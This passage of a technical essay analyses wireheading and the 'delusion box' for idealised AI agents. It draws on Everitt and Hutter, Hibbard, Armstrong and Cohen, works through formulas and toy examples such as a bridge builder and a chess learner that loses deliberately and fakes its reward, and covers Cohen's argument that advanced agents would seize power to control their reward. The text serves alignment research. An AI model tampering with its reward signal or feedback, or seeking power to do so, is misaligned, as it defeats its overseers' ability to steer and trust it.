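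The reply is right that nobody needs a list of delusions. If $U$ can recognise a bridge, it gives F a score of 0 because F contains no bridge, and it does not have to recognise the painted screen. This is an advantage over a utility function that prohibits suspicious actions one by one, because $U$ still works when the designer forgets a type of forgery, as long as the forgery is not itself a bridge.

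However, the reply assumes that $U$ can recognise a bridge in any program. If $U$ did this by checking whether the program printed bridge-like images, it would score F as highly as R, and the agent would again value its observations. The objection is therefore right that something difficult remains to be specified, but the difficulty is more in defining a bridge than in defining a delusion box.

Everitt and Hutter make the specification easy by starting from a set of states that the agent and its designer already share. Their utility agent values an action at

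$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's belief that action $a$ leads to state $s$. The formula contains no reward. A reward-maximising agent would instead predict the reward that it would observe in each state and average that.

Removing the reward from the formula does not guarantee that the agent values the right thing. The state, as defined here, includes any distortion of the agent's signals, so a function of the state can depend on that distortion. Suppose that trying to build a bridge succeeds with probability 0.7, while a device on the camera always displays a bridge but builds nothing. If utility is 1 when the bridge exists and 0 otherwise, building has an expected utility of 0.7 and the device has 0. A utility based on the camera's output is also a function of the state, but it gives 0.7 to building and 1 to the device.

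Everitt and Hutter give the general version of this second function. It assigns each state the reward that the agent would observe there, so it reaches its maximum wherever a distortion fixes the observed reward at 1. They write that it "strongly endorses self-delusion". To exclude such functions, they define a class of utilities that depend only on the inner state, which is the state of the world apart from any distortion of the agent's signals. They claim that an agent with a utility in this class has no incentive to delude itself.

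These agents cannot wirehead in quite the way Olds and Milner's rats did. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) pointed out that the delusion box is a precise analogue of the rats' wire only for agents with a reward signal. He also told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based functions differ in spirit from Everitt and Hutter's inner-state functions. One difference is that Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so nobody can specify in advance how to separate the inner state from the distortion.

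### When the goal's terms disappear

An agent that learns its model of the world may later replace that model. Suppose an eighteenth-century designer builds an agent to keep as much caloric as possible in a room. Chemists of the time believed that caloric was a fluid that carried heat. The agent studies the room and replaces its model with a better one, in which heat is the motion of particles. The new model contains no caloric, so the agent's utility function now refers to nothing, even though the room is as warm as before.

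When an agent adopts a new model, a goal defined by the states or objects of its old model may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc named this an ontological crisis in 2011. The agent cannot plan until a person or procedure gives the goal a definite meaning in the new model. De Blanc suggested looking for a mapping between the old and new states that preserves, as closely as possible, how states lead to one another. The agent can then use this mapping to transfer its old utilities to the new model.

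A mapping that preserves behaviour would probably work for caloric. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones in both the caloric theory and the particle theory, so a good mapping would connect "much caloric" with "fast particles", and the agent would keep the room warm. But such a mapping need not preserve what mattered to the designer. A crude model might have a single entry for diamond, while a better one distinguishes mined diamonds from manufactured ones. The two kinds behave almost identically, so their behaviour gives the agent little guidance about whether the designer wanted both.

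Hibbard's agent faces this problem whenever its best program changes, because it has to match its specifications against the new model. The match may fail or find something different. For example, photographs of a bridge might match a bridge in one model and a painted screen in another.

In Mennen's version no crisis can occur, because $U$ assigns a utility to every program from the start. An agent that discovers that heat is motion only moves weight between programs that already have utilities. But the designer must settle every possible translation in advance, including those for theories nobody has thought of yet. The problem does not arise in Everitt and Hutter's model, because its set of states is fixed.

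Even a complete $U$ is useful only if the true world, or something very like it, is on the agent's list. If the world is too complex for any program there, the agent will rely on approximations that predict its observations well. Such a program can predict every camera image correctly and still be wrong about everything the camera never shows, so the agent may compute its utility from a bridge that does not exist.

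### Utilities over histories

Wyeth and Hutter had the more modest aim of extending AIXI to utility functions over histories. Earlier writers had suggested such functions, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they were the first to define a general class of them rigorously and show how optimal policies follow.

One problem comes from programs that stop printing. AIXI cannot remove these from its list, since no algorithm can identify them all, so the probabilities of its next observations may add up to less than 1. For agents that maximize reward, researchers commonly treat the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent receives no reward. But a general utility function needs an explicit value for a history that breaks off.

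Their example shows how much this matters. Rewards are weighted by one half at the first step, and the weight halves at each later step. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise stops the environment. If stopping means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then assumes the worst continuation that its hypotheses leave open, a calculation called a Choquet integral. The lowest possible reward in the example is 1, so the agent counts at least 1 for every later step. This raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, and the agent should now choose it. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that such pessimism is justified in general. One technical advantage is that, for suitable utility functions, an algorithm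 can approximate the value of the best policy from below, which is not always possible when missing probability is treated as death.

Their proof that an optimal policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly equal utilities to histories that agree for long enough. They use an example much like Mennen's to show why some such condition is necessary.

A utility over histories is still not a utility over hidden states. Wyeth and Hutter's hypotheses assign probabilities only to observations, not to the hidden states behind them. R and F produce the same observations, so they count as one hypothesis in this framework, and no utility over histories can rank the world with the bridge above the world with the screen.

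It is possible to convert one kind of utility into the other, at a price. Given Mennen's $U$, define the utility of a history as the average of $U$ over the programs that fit it:

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}\,U(q,a(h))}{\sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}}$$

Here $a(h)$ denotes the actions in $h$. An agent that maximises this $u$ at the end of its life makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. But the formula contains the prior and a judgement of every program, so a designer must solve the problem of recognising bridges before writing it down.

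The converted function may also be discontinuous. Let $U$ be 0 for every program that prints only zeros whatever the agent does, and 1 for every other program. A history containing a 1 rules out all the programs of the first kind and so has utility 1, whereas an endless history of zeros never rules them out, so its utility stays below 1. A history can therefore match the endless zeros for arbitrarily long before its first 1 and still have utility 1, which makes the function discontinuous at the endless zeros. Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework subsumes earlier proposals, including Mennen's, but their existence result does not cover this case. Mennen's own theorem does, because this $U$ does not depend on the agent's actions and so satisfies his condition automatically.

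## Why would a state-valuing agent with perfect memory refuse to be deluded?

Suppose a universal agent's utility function correctly identifies a sound bridge, and nothing can alter the agent's memory. If the agent works on the bridge, a sound one will stand at the end with probability 0.8. If it instead enters a machine that shows it a finished bridge, the probability is 0.3, because somebody else may build one. Either way, the agent receives one signal at the end, "good" or "bad". This signal is correct 90% of the time outside the machine and is always "good" inside it.

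A reward-maximising agent that gets 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad" compares its chances of seeing "good". If it works, the chance is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The chance is 1 in the machine, so the agent enters. A state-valuing agent assigns a utility of 1 to a sound bridge and 0 to any other outcome. Its expected utility is 0.8 if it goes on working and 0.3 if it enters the machine, so it goes on working.

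The argument for refusal is that when the state-valuing agent compares its plans, the machine's false signal adds nothing to the value of entering the machine. If the agent did enter, it would remember doing so and would not believe what the machine showed it.

### Why the false signal adds nothing

Everitt and Hutter prove the first step for an agent that takes one action and then receives one reward. They write $\check{s}$ for the inner state, which includes the bridge, and $d$ for the delusion, the function that distorts the reward signal. Let $B(\check{s},d \mid a)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to ending up with this pair after action $a$. If its utility depends only on the inner state, the value of the action is

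$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s},\,d} B(\check{s},d \mid a)\,u(\check{s}) = \sum_{\check{s}} u(\check{s}) \sum_{d} B(\check{s},d \mid a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s}).$$

The utility is the same for every $d$, so it can move outside the sum over $d$. That sum is then the total probability of $\check{s}$, and the delusion no longer appears in the expression. Two actions that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the agent's signals.

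Everitt and Hutter call this proof immediate. The assumption that $u$ ignores $d$ does almost all of the work. It does not hold for the utility function, mentioned earlier, that scores each state by the reward the agent would observe there. If $u'(\check{s})$ is the true reward, this function is

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(\check{s},d) = d\big(u'(\check{s})\big).$$

Because it changes with $d$, we cannot move it outside the sum, and the proof fails. In the bridge example, the ordinary sensor leaves the reward unchanged nine times out of ten and flips it otherwise, while the machine turns every reward into 1. The average of $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is then 0.74 for working and 1 for entering the machine, the same as for the reward-maximising agent, so an agent with this utility function would enter.

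A designer may not manage to exclude the delusion completely. Everitt and Hutter also consider utilities that change by at most $\epsilon$ when only the delusion changes, and show that the value of any action is then within $\epsilon$ of its value without the delusion. In the worst case, the agent overrates entering by $\epsilon$ and underrates working by $\epsilon$, so it still refuses if working is better by more than $2\epsilon$. Here the difference is 0.5, so the agent refuses for any $\epsilon$ below 0.25. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a designer might keep $\epsilon$ small by summing scores for many small pieces of the state, provided the delusion takes up only a few of them.

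### Why the agent would not believe the machine

A belief-maximising agent might seem easier to tempt, because it cares only whether it will later believe the bridge is sound, and the machine appears to offer it that belief.

But if the agent has perfect memory, its history after entering contains both the action "enter" and the signal "good". The machine shows "good" whether or not there is a bridge, so the signal is no evidence either way. The agent would look at a finished bridge and still assign a probability of 0.3 to the bridge existing.

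If the agent works instead, the signal does affect its beliefs. Seeing "good" raises the probability of a sound bridge to $0.72/0.74$, or about 0.97. Seeing "bad" lowers it to $0.08/0.26$, or about 0.31. The agent expects to see "good" with probability 0.74 and "bad" with probability 0.26, so the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each signal is, is $0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8$, the same as before the signal.

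They do so for every action, not just in this example. Let $\hat{u}(h)$ be the utility that the agent expects, given its history:

$$\hat{u}(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,u(s).$$

Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report uses the same kind of average to compare a designer's utility over states with an agent's utility over histories. Now suppose the agent has history $h$ and is considering action $a$. Its expected later estimate is

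$$\sum_o P(o \mid ha)\,\hat{u}(hao) = \sum_s u(s) \sum_o P(s,o \mid ha) = \sum_s P(s \mid ha)\,u(s).$$

The first equality holds because the probability of an observation times the probability of a state given that observation is their joint probability. The second follows from summing over all the observations. This applies the law of total expectation, by which the average of an agent's possible later estimates equals its present estimate.

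A belief-maximising agent maximises the left-hand side and a state-valuing agent maximises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal for every action, so the agents make the same choices. No action can raise the agent's expected later estimate of utility above the utility it now expects from that action, so an agent that wants to believe a bridge is sound does best by building a sound bridge.

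The same reasoning covers plans with many steps, as long as the agent correctly foresees how it will act after each observation.

The derivation assumes perfect memory in the term $\hat{u}(hao)$, which includes the action $a$. An agent that forgot it had chosen "enter" could mistake the machine's display for an accurate signal, and the equation would no longer describe its beliefs.

The machine could also run its display while the agent goes on working, which changes the signal but not the bridge. The three agents then value their options as follows:

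| Agent | Work with the honest signal | Enter the machine | Work with the display on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| State-valuing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Belief-maximising | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The agent's beliefs may still be false. With probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, the agent works, the bridge is unsound and the honest signal is wrongly "good", so the agent becomes 97% confident in a bad bridge. But it cannot expect, by its present beliefs, to gain from such errors on average.

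### Agents that want to feel sure

The two agents make the same choice only if the belief-maximising agent cares about the average of its later estimates. Suppose it instead wants to be at least 75% confident that the bridge is sound, and gains nothing from further confidence. If it works and sees the honest signal, it reaches that level with probability 0.74. If it works with the display on, it learns nothing and stays at 80%, so it is certain to succeed. It would therefore choose to work with the display on.

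The agent still would not enter the machine, because its confidence that the bridge is sound would stay at 30%. A more elaborate machine would not help much. As long as the bridge has a 30% chance of being sound, the agent's possible later estimates must average 30%, so it can reach 75% confidence at most 40% of the time.

An agent that relies on its single most probable program, as Hibbard's does, has a similar problem. Suppose the sound bridge and the unsound one belong to different programs. After working with the display on, the agent would treat the 80% chance that the bridge is sound as a certainty and score the result as 1. With the honest signal, it would expect to score 1 with probability 0.74 and 0 otherwise. It would prefer the display, even though the bridge is equally likely to be sound either way. The derivation only works for an agent that averages over all its hypotheses.

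### What a scrambled signal costs

In the table, the state-valuing agent is indifferent to whether the display is on while it works, because it has nothing left to decide once the signal arrives. Suppose that, after the signal arrives, it can either keep the bridge or replace it with a smaller one that is certain to be sound and is worth 0.5.

With the display on, the agent keeps the bridge, which is worth 0.8. With the honest signal, it keeps the bridge after "good" and replaces it after "bad", when the chance that it is sound has fallen to 0.31. The value of this plan is

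$$0.72 + 0.26 \times 0.5 = 0.85.$$

The display would therefore reduce the value to the agent by 0.05. A less thorough machine, which turned half of the "bad" signals into "good", would lower the value to 0.825.

A general result about information lies behind these numbers. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility should never turn down free information before it makes a choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If $b$ is the choice the agent makes after observing $o$, the theorem is

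$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_b \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,u(s,b) \;\geq\; \max_b \sum_s P(s)\,u(s,b).$$

The agent makes one choice for all cases on the right and the best choice for each observation on the left. An agent that has looked can always do what it would have done without looking, so looking cannot lower its expected utility. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing tax regimes for the United States. If it picks the regime that yields the highest income in each state, the national total must be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime.

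Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, so extending it to scrambling takes one more step. Suppose the agent has received the scrambled signal and can now see the honest one too, without giving anything up. By the theorem, it loses nothing in expectation by looking. But once it has the honest signal, the scrambled one adds nothing useful, because the machine made it from the honest signal and perhaps some coin tosses. The honest signal alone is therefore worth as much as both together, and so at least as much as the scrambled signal alone.

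An agent would lose nothing by only swapping "good" and "bad", because it could undo the swap if it remembered it. But no machine can make a signal more informative using only the signal itself. Everitt and Hutter support this point with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a diagram of the agent's situation in which arrows represent causes. If every path from an observation to the agent's utility passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. The bridge example has this structure, because the signal can affect the bridge only through the agent's decision whether to replace the bridge. For a reward-maximising agent, the signal also has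 a direct path to utility, so the argument does not apply.

### When free information can hurt

Good's theorem has conditions, and philosophers have found cases in which it fails. *Don't Look Now* describes a person who glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. The person can judge the hand's position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the glance supports the false conclusion that the number is even. Likewise, whenever the hand is at an even number, a glance supports "odd".

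Suppose instead that the person gets a slightly longer look whenever the number is odd, which is enough to identify it exactly, but doesn't notice the difference. Their confidence in "odd" will then rise to 1 if the number is odd and to about 0.67 if it is even. The average is 0.83, though the chance beforehand was 0.5. Somebody who wanted to believe "odd" could therefore expect to become more confident of it just by looking, and the equality between the state-valuing and belief-maximising agents would no longer hold.

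These examples depend on the controversial claim that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow leave that claim unsettled and argue only that the theorem is less obvious than it looks. A universal agent with perfect memory avoids the problem by definition. Its observation may be a blurred image of a clock, but it stores that exact image, and different images always count as different observations. The value of information also doesn't depend on learning something for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to people who use Richard Jeffrey's rule to revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence.

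Looking can also change the situation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who would rather not know who the villain is before starting a crime novel. A state-valuing agent could have the same preference if the state it valued included its own suspense. It might then use a machine that hid the ending, without believing anything false.

In another example, a reliable predictor has put \$1 in a black box if she predicted that a person would look out of the window, and \$2 in a white box if she predicted otherwise. The person thinks both predictions are equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, with an expected payoff of \$1. After looking, they become confident that she predicted they would look, and take the black box, which had an expected payoff of only \$0.50 beforehand. Universal agents do not seem vulnerable to this. Only observations remove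 programs from their list, so the act of looking would leave both predictions equally likely, and the agent would still take the white box.

### When the agent would use the machine anyway

The argument shows that a state-valuing agent has no incentive to delude itself, which is weaker than showing that it is averse to delusion. If the agent has no further use for the signal, as at the last step of its life, it may be indifferent between a true signal and a false one. Ring and Orseau have their agents break ties by a fixed ordering of the possible actions, so such an agent might turn on the display without having a reason to. Everitt and Hutter expect that self-delusion will usually take deliberate effort that the agent could have spent on something else. Even a tiny loss of this kind would break the tie in favour of the true signal.

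The agent would also enter the machine if doing so gave the bridge a better chance of being finished. Suppose the machine's owner promises that, if the agent enters, he will send a crew that will finish the bridge with probability 0.9. The agent should accept, because the probability is only 0.8 if it works on the bridge itself and 0.85 with the option of a replacement. It then sees a false signal but is not deceived, because it remembers the deal and assigns probability 0.9 to the bridge being finished.

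Threats work the same way. Suppose the owner will sabotage the site unless the agent enters. If working would then succeed with probability only 0.1, the agent should enter, because that gives it a 0.3 probability of success. Ring and Orseau expect a related agent, whose only goal is to preserve its own code, to avoid the delusion box because it needs accurate information about threats to that code. But if the environment modifies agents that do not use the box, the best policy is to use it.

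An agent may also enter the deluding machine by mistake. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent that computes its utility from a model of the world needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, an agent that mistook the deluding machine for a crane might climb in to work on the bridge.

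Finally, an agent that refuses the machine can still be deluded if somebody else switches one on, because its perfect memory does not record what others do out of its sight.

Suppose the agent works on the bridge and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has set its signal to always read "good". Seeing "good" then raises its confidence that the bridge is sound to about 95%, instead of 97%. If somebody really has set the signal this way, it carries no information and the agent's confidence should stay at 80%. In that case, there is a 20% chance that the bridge is unsound and the agent will keep it instead of replacing it.

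## Does it still refuse if it must learn what it values?

The bridge builder refused the machine because its designer had given it a utility function that identifies a sound bridge. Everitt and Hutter point out that other goals, such as making humans happy, are too vague for a designer to specify easily. For these they turn to value learning, citing Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011).

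A value-learning agent tries to satisfy a true utility function, $u^*$, that it has to infer from its observations. It still cares about the state of the world, but a false signal can do more damage to it than to the bridge builder, because the signal can mislead it about whether a bridge is worth having as well as whether the bridge is sound.

In Everitt and Hutter's version, value reinforcement learning, the agent uses the reward as evidence about $u^*$. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state $s$ and issues the inner reward $u^*(s)$. The agent sees this reward only through sensors that it may have altered.

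### Losing on purpose

Suppose the agent plays chess and can choose between a neutral result and a loss. It can also set its reward sensor however it likes. It is considering two utility functions, and the more probable one is in fact true:

| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent sees a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate that would have given a different reward and rescales the rest:

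$$C(u \mid s,r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r \mid s)}$$

Here $C(u)$ is the prior probability of $u$, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give $s$ the reward $r$.

The agent values an action by predicting the resulting state and reward, and then scoring that state with the candidates it will believe in by then:

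$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

$B$ stands for the agent's predictions about states and observed rewards.

A neutral result is worth 0 because both candidates assign it 0. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, it expects to see −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so losing is worth −1/3. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, it discards $u_1$, because only $u_2$ gives a loss a reward of 1. It is then certain of $u_2$ and values the loss at 1. The best plan is to lose on purpose and fake the reward. The agent has to lose because neither candidate gives a neutral result a reward of 1, so a fake 1 after a neutral result would be inconsistent with both.

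The same thing happens with any set of candidates. Once the agent has seen $r$, every remaining candidate assigns the state exactly $r$, so their average is also $r$. As long as each possible reward fits at least one candidate, an action's value is the reward the agent expects to observe. Everitt and Hutter conclude that this unconstrained learner is equivalent to a reward-maximising agent.

### Why remembering the fake does not help

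The learner may remember that it fixed the sensor at 1, and it predicts the resulting observed reward with certainty. Its mistake is to update as if that reward were the inner reward.

Under a better rule, the agent would judge each candidate by what it would lead the agent to see, given the state of the sensor. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent sees a 1 under either candidate, so the observation favors neither. The probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3, losing is worth −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral result.

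The bridge builder could not expect to raise its estimates by faking a signal, because the average of its possible later beliefs equalled its present belief. This equality holds only if an agent updates with the same probabilities it predicts with. The chess learner predicts with $B$ and updates with $C$, so it can foresee that its belief in $u_2$ will rise from 1/3 to 1.

Everitt and Hutter think the better rule would probably solve the problem directly. But a designer would have to specify how each state distorts the reward, which may be too hard if the agent represents states in a form that people cannot interpret, as a neural network does. An agent that learns the goal from a person's behaviour or advice, instead of from rewards, could likewise tamper with what it sees or hears until the evidence favours an easier goal.

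### The repair

Everitt and Hutter leave the update rule alone and restrict the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The reward the agent predicts must match what the candidate utility functions imply. Losing with an accurate sensor passes this test, but losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails because the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the candidates give that reward a probability of only 1/3.

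The restriction ensures that, in each possible state, the agent's expected later belief in a candidate equals its present belief. To see this, multiply both sides of the update formula by $B(r \mid s)$. This cancels the matching $C(r \mid s)$ and leaves

$$C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s) = C(u)\,[u(s)=r].$$

Adding up the left-hand side over all rewards gives the expected later belief in $u$. Adding up the right-hand side gives $C(u)$, because $u$ gives each state exactly one reward. Substituting this result into the value formula gives Everitt and Hutter's Theorem 14:

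$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent no longer maximizes the observed reward. Instead, it picks the permitted action whose resulting states score best under its present beliefs about $u^*$. In the chess example, it compares 0 for the neutral result with −1/3 for losing, so it doesn't lose on purpose. As with a fixed utility function, the candidate utility functions must depend only on the inner state, or the agent might value the distortion for its own sake.

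The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone who looks in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change the person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. The restriction rules out actions like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

An agent built to maximise the final formula directly would never learn if $C(u)$ stayed fixed. If the designer instead updated $C(u)$ after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at each step, which would give it a reason to stop its later selves from learning, perhaps by removing its own ability to learn. The restricted agent avoids this conflict because its value formula already refers to what the agent will believe later.

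Everitt and Hutter make a small mistake in their worked example when they say that the restriction also permits two distortions, a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their definition, it does permit them after a neutral result, where both candidates give 0 and neither distortion changes it. But after a loss, the stuck sensor shows a 0 that neither candidate allows, and the swapped sensor shows a 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The restriction therefore forbids both, though this doesn't change the agent's choice.

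### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the restriction in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and an agent could move to any state.

The restricted learner first had to work out $C(u)$, the probability of each of the ten utility functions, from its reward predictions. The experimenters gave it two states in which the sensor was certainly accurate. Each state supplied only seven equations, one for the probability of each reward, so the learner needed two well-chosen states to determine all ten probabilities.

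The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted learner recovered $C(u)$ accurately, and under most parameter settings its permitted actions led only to states with an honest sensor. The result confirms that the method works when an agent knows exactly what each state does and somebody has identified two states with honest sensors. It provides little evidence about how hard it would be to meet those conditions in a larger world.

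### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately, and whether simplicity-based priors over all computable environments and utility functions could be made consistent enough. A universal agent would need an answer to the second question.

The restriction is also strict, because a single bad state rules out an action. If every action had even a tiny chance of breaking the sensor in a way the agent would notice in its predictions, the agent would have no permitted actions, and the theorem assumes there is at least one. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the match could hold on average over states instead.

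The theorem also does not rule out accidental delusion, which Everitt and Hutter set aside by assumption. An agent that expects a neutral result may leave its sensor stuck at 0, because the restriction allows this and the agent loses nothing by doing so.

Finally, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. It never has to use what it has learned.

### Learning over many steps

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with the banker's goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the doctor's goal.

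If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In a riggable process, an agent may even follow a plan certain to earn less under every goal it is considering, to influence which goal it ends up with. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem, feedback tampering, in which an agent manipulates the feedback that trains its reward function.

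Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable, meaning that no choice changes the expected goal. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on which parent the child asks.

This remaining influence can do harm. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch its goal to the opponent winning, without changing which side it will play. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should switch, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. If it could win half its games when it tried to win and lose all of them on purpose, switching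 would raise its expected score from 0.5 to 1.

Everitt and Hutter's one-step condition blocks this kind of trick by keeping the expected belief fixed within each resulting state, so the learned goal cannot correlate with the outcome. An agent with many steps can't simply apply the same condition to its final states, because it is supposed to act on what it learns, which should make the outcome correlate with its goal.

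Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement than unriggability, which is that the learning process be uninfluenceable. This means that the environment alone determines the goal, and the agent's actions only help to reveal it. The child's process meets this requirement if the parents are certain to agree. It would also do so if the goal were whatever the mother would say if asked, since asking the father could not change that. Armstrong and colleagues give a method, based on similar counterfactuals, for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

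An uninfluenceable learner updates its beliefs about the goal as it does any other belief about the world, so the argument for the bridge builder's refusal also applies to it. But someone still has to specify how the environment determines the goal.

### Can evidence separate the goal from the signal?

A utility function that scores each state by the observed reward fits every reward, genuine or fake. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a value learner's prior might give this function too little weight to matter.

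*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases a general argument on a similar ambiguity. If people send an agent a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, the agent may suppose that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent could suppose that its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, it could hold a card reading "1" in front of the camera. It would receive a reward of 1, which is evidence that the reward follows what the camera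 sees rather than what the box displays. No such test could support the box hypothesis, because the reward always depends on what the camera sees.

This test settles the question for an agent that only wants to predict its reward. A value learner could also consider the hypothesis that the number on the box is what matters and the card only hid it. That hypothesis also predicts a 1, so the test doesn't change the prior odds between the two goals. The agent is in the same position as one that cannot tell a real bridge from a painted screen.

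Suppose the bridge builder assigns probability $p$ to the "good" signal being what matters, and $1-p$ to the bridge. With the earlier probabilities, working and entering the machine are worth

$$0.8(1-p) + 0.74p \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3(1-p) + p,$$

so the agent enters the machine only if $p$ is above about 0.66. But if it can run the machine's display while it works, it gets $0.8(1-p) + p$, which beats both plans for any $p$ between 0 and 1. It builds the bridge and fakes the signal. If it also needs the honest signal to decide whether to replace the bridge, which was worth 0.05, it fakes the signal only when $p$ is above about 0.16.

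Under Everitt and Hutter's restriction, a small doubt about the goal would not be enough to permit the fake. The agent could not fix the reward at 1 as long as any remaining candidate gives a possible resulting state a different score.

### The assumptions and the replies

Cohen defends the paper's assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The paper assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, rationally weighs the benefits of learning against the downsides, and doesn't start with a large bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal. It also assumes that the agent can run a test to distinguish this hypothesis from the alternative, and that the agent would lose little by running it under either hypothesis.

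Two further assumptions concern whether the agent could succeed if people resisted. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. The other is that an advanced agent can beat a weaker one whenever winning is possible. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the incentive as one to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in how reward is provided.

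The assumption about bias is the most doubtful one for a universal agent, because it depends on the prior. Cohen concedes that the assumption may fail for an agent that has only seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that stores the result. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model much of that anyway, so the hypothesis about the signal adds little complexity.

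Some critics object that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, just as most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems. Cohen replies that an agent that had to master one unfamiliar video game after another would need to investigate where reward came from in each. He adds that people have innate drives and do not learn all their goals from reward. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. A value learner does not pursue reward for its own sake, but the argument still applies to it if it treats the signal as a possible goal.

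Other replies change the agent so that one of the assumptions fails. A short-sighted agent has less to gain from a test that uses up much of the time it cares about. A sufficiently pessimistic agent may not explore as the argument requires, and one that has stopped learning cannot use a test. Cohen also discusses confining an agent and its human operator together, so that the agent cannot reach the source of its reward during its task.

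The ambiguity would also disappear if the designer gave the agent a complete and correct model of its world, including what the reward was meant to report. Cohen thinks this is possible for chess but not for the real world, which nobody knows how to write as a program.

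## Is this the choice that Nozick's experience machine offers people?

Decades before Ring and Orseau defined the delusion box, Robert Nozick (1974) described a similar device in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person actually floated in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Nozick asked readers whether they should plug in for life.

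Nozick stipulated that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others, and that "while in the tank you won't know that you're there". In a 1989 book, he made the second point more explicit. When you enter the machine, you forget that you have done so, so knowing about it doesn't spoil your pleasure.

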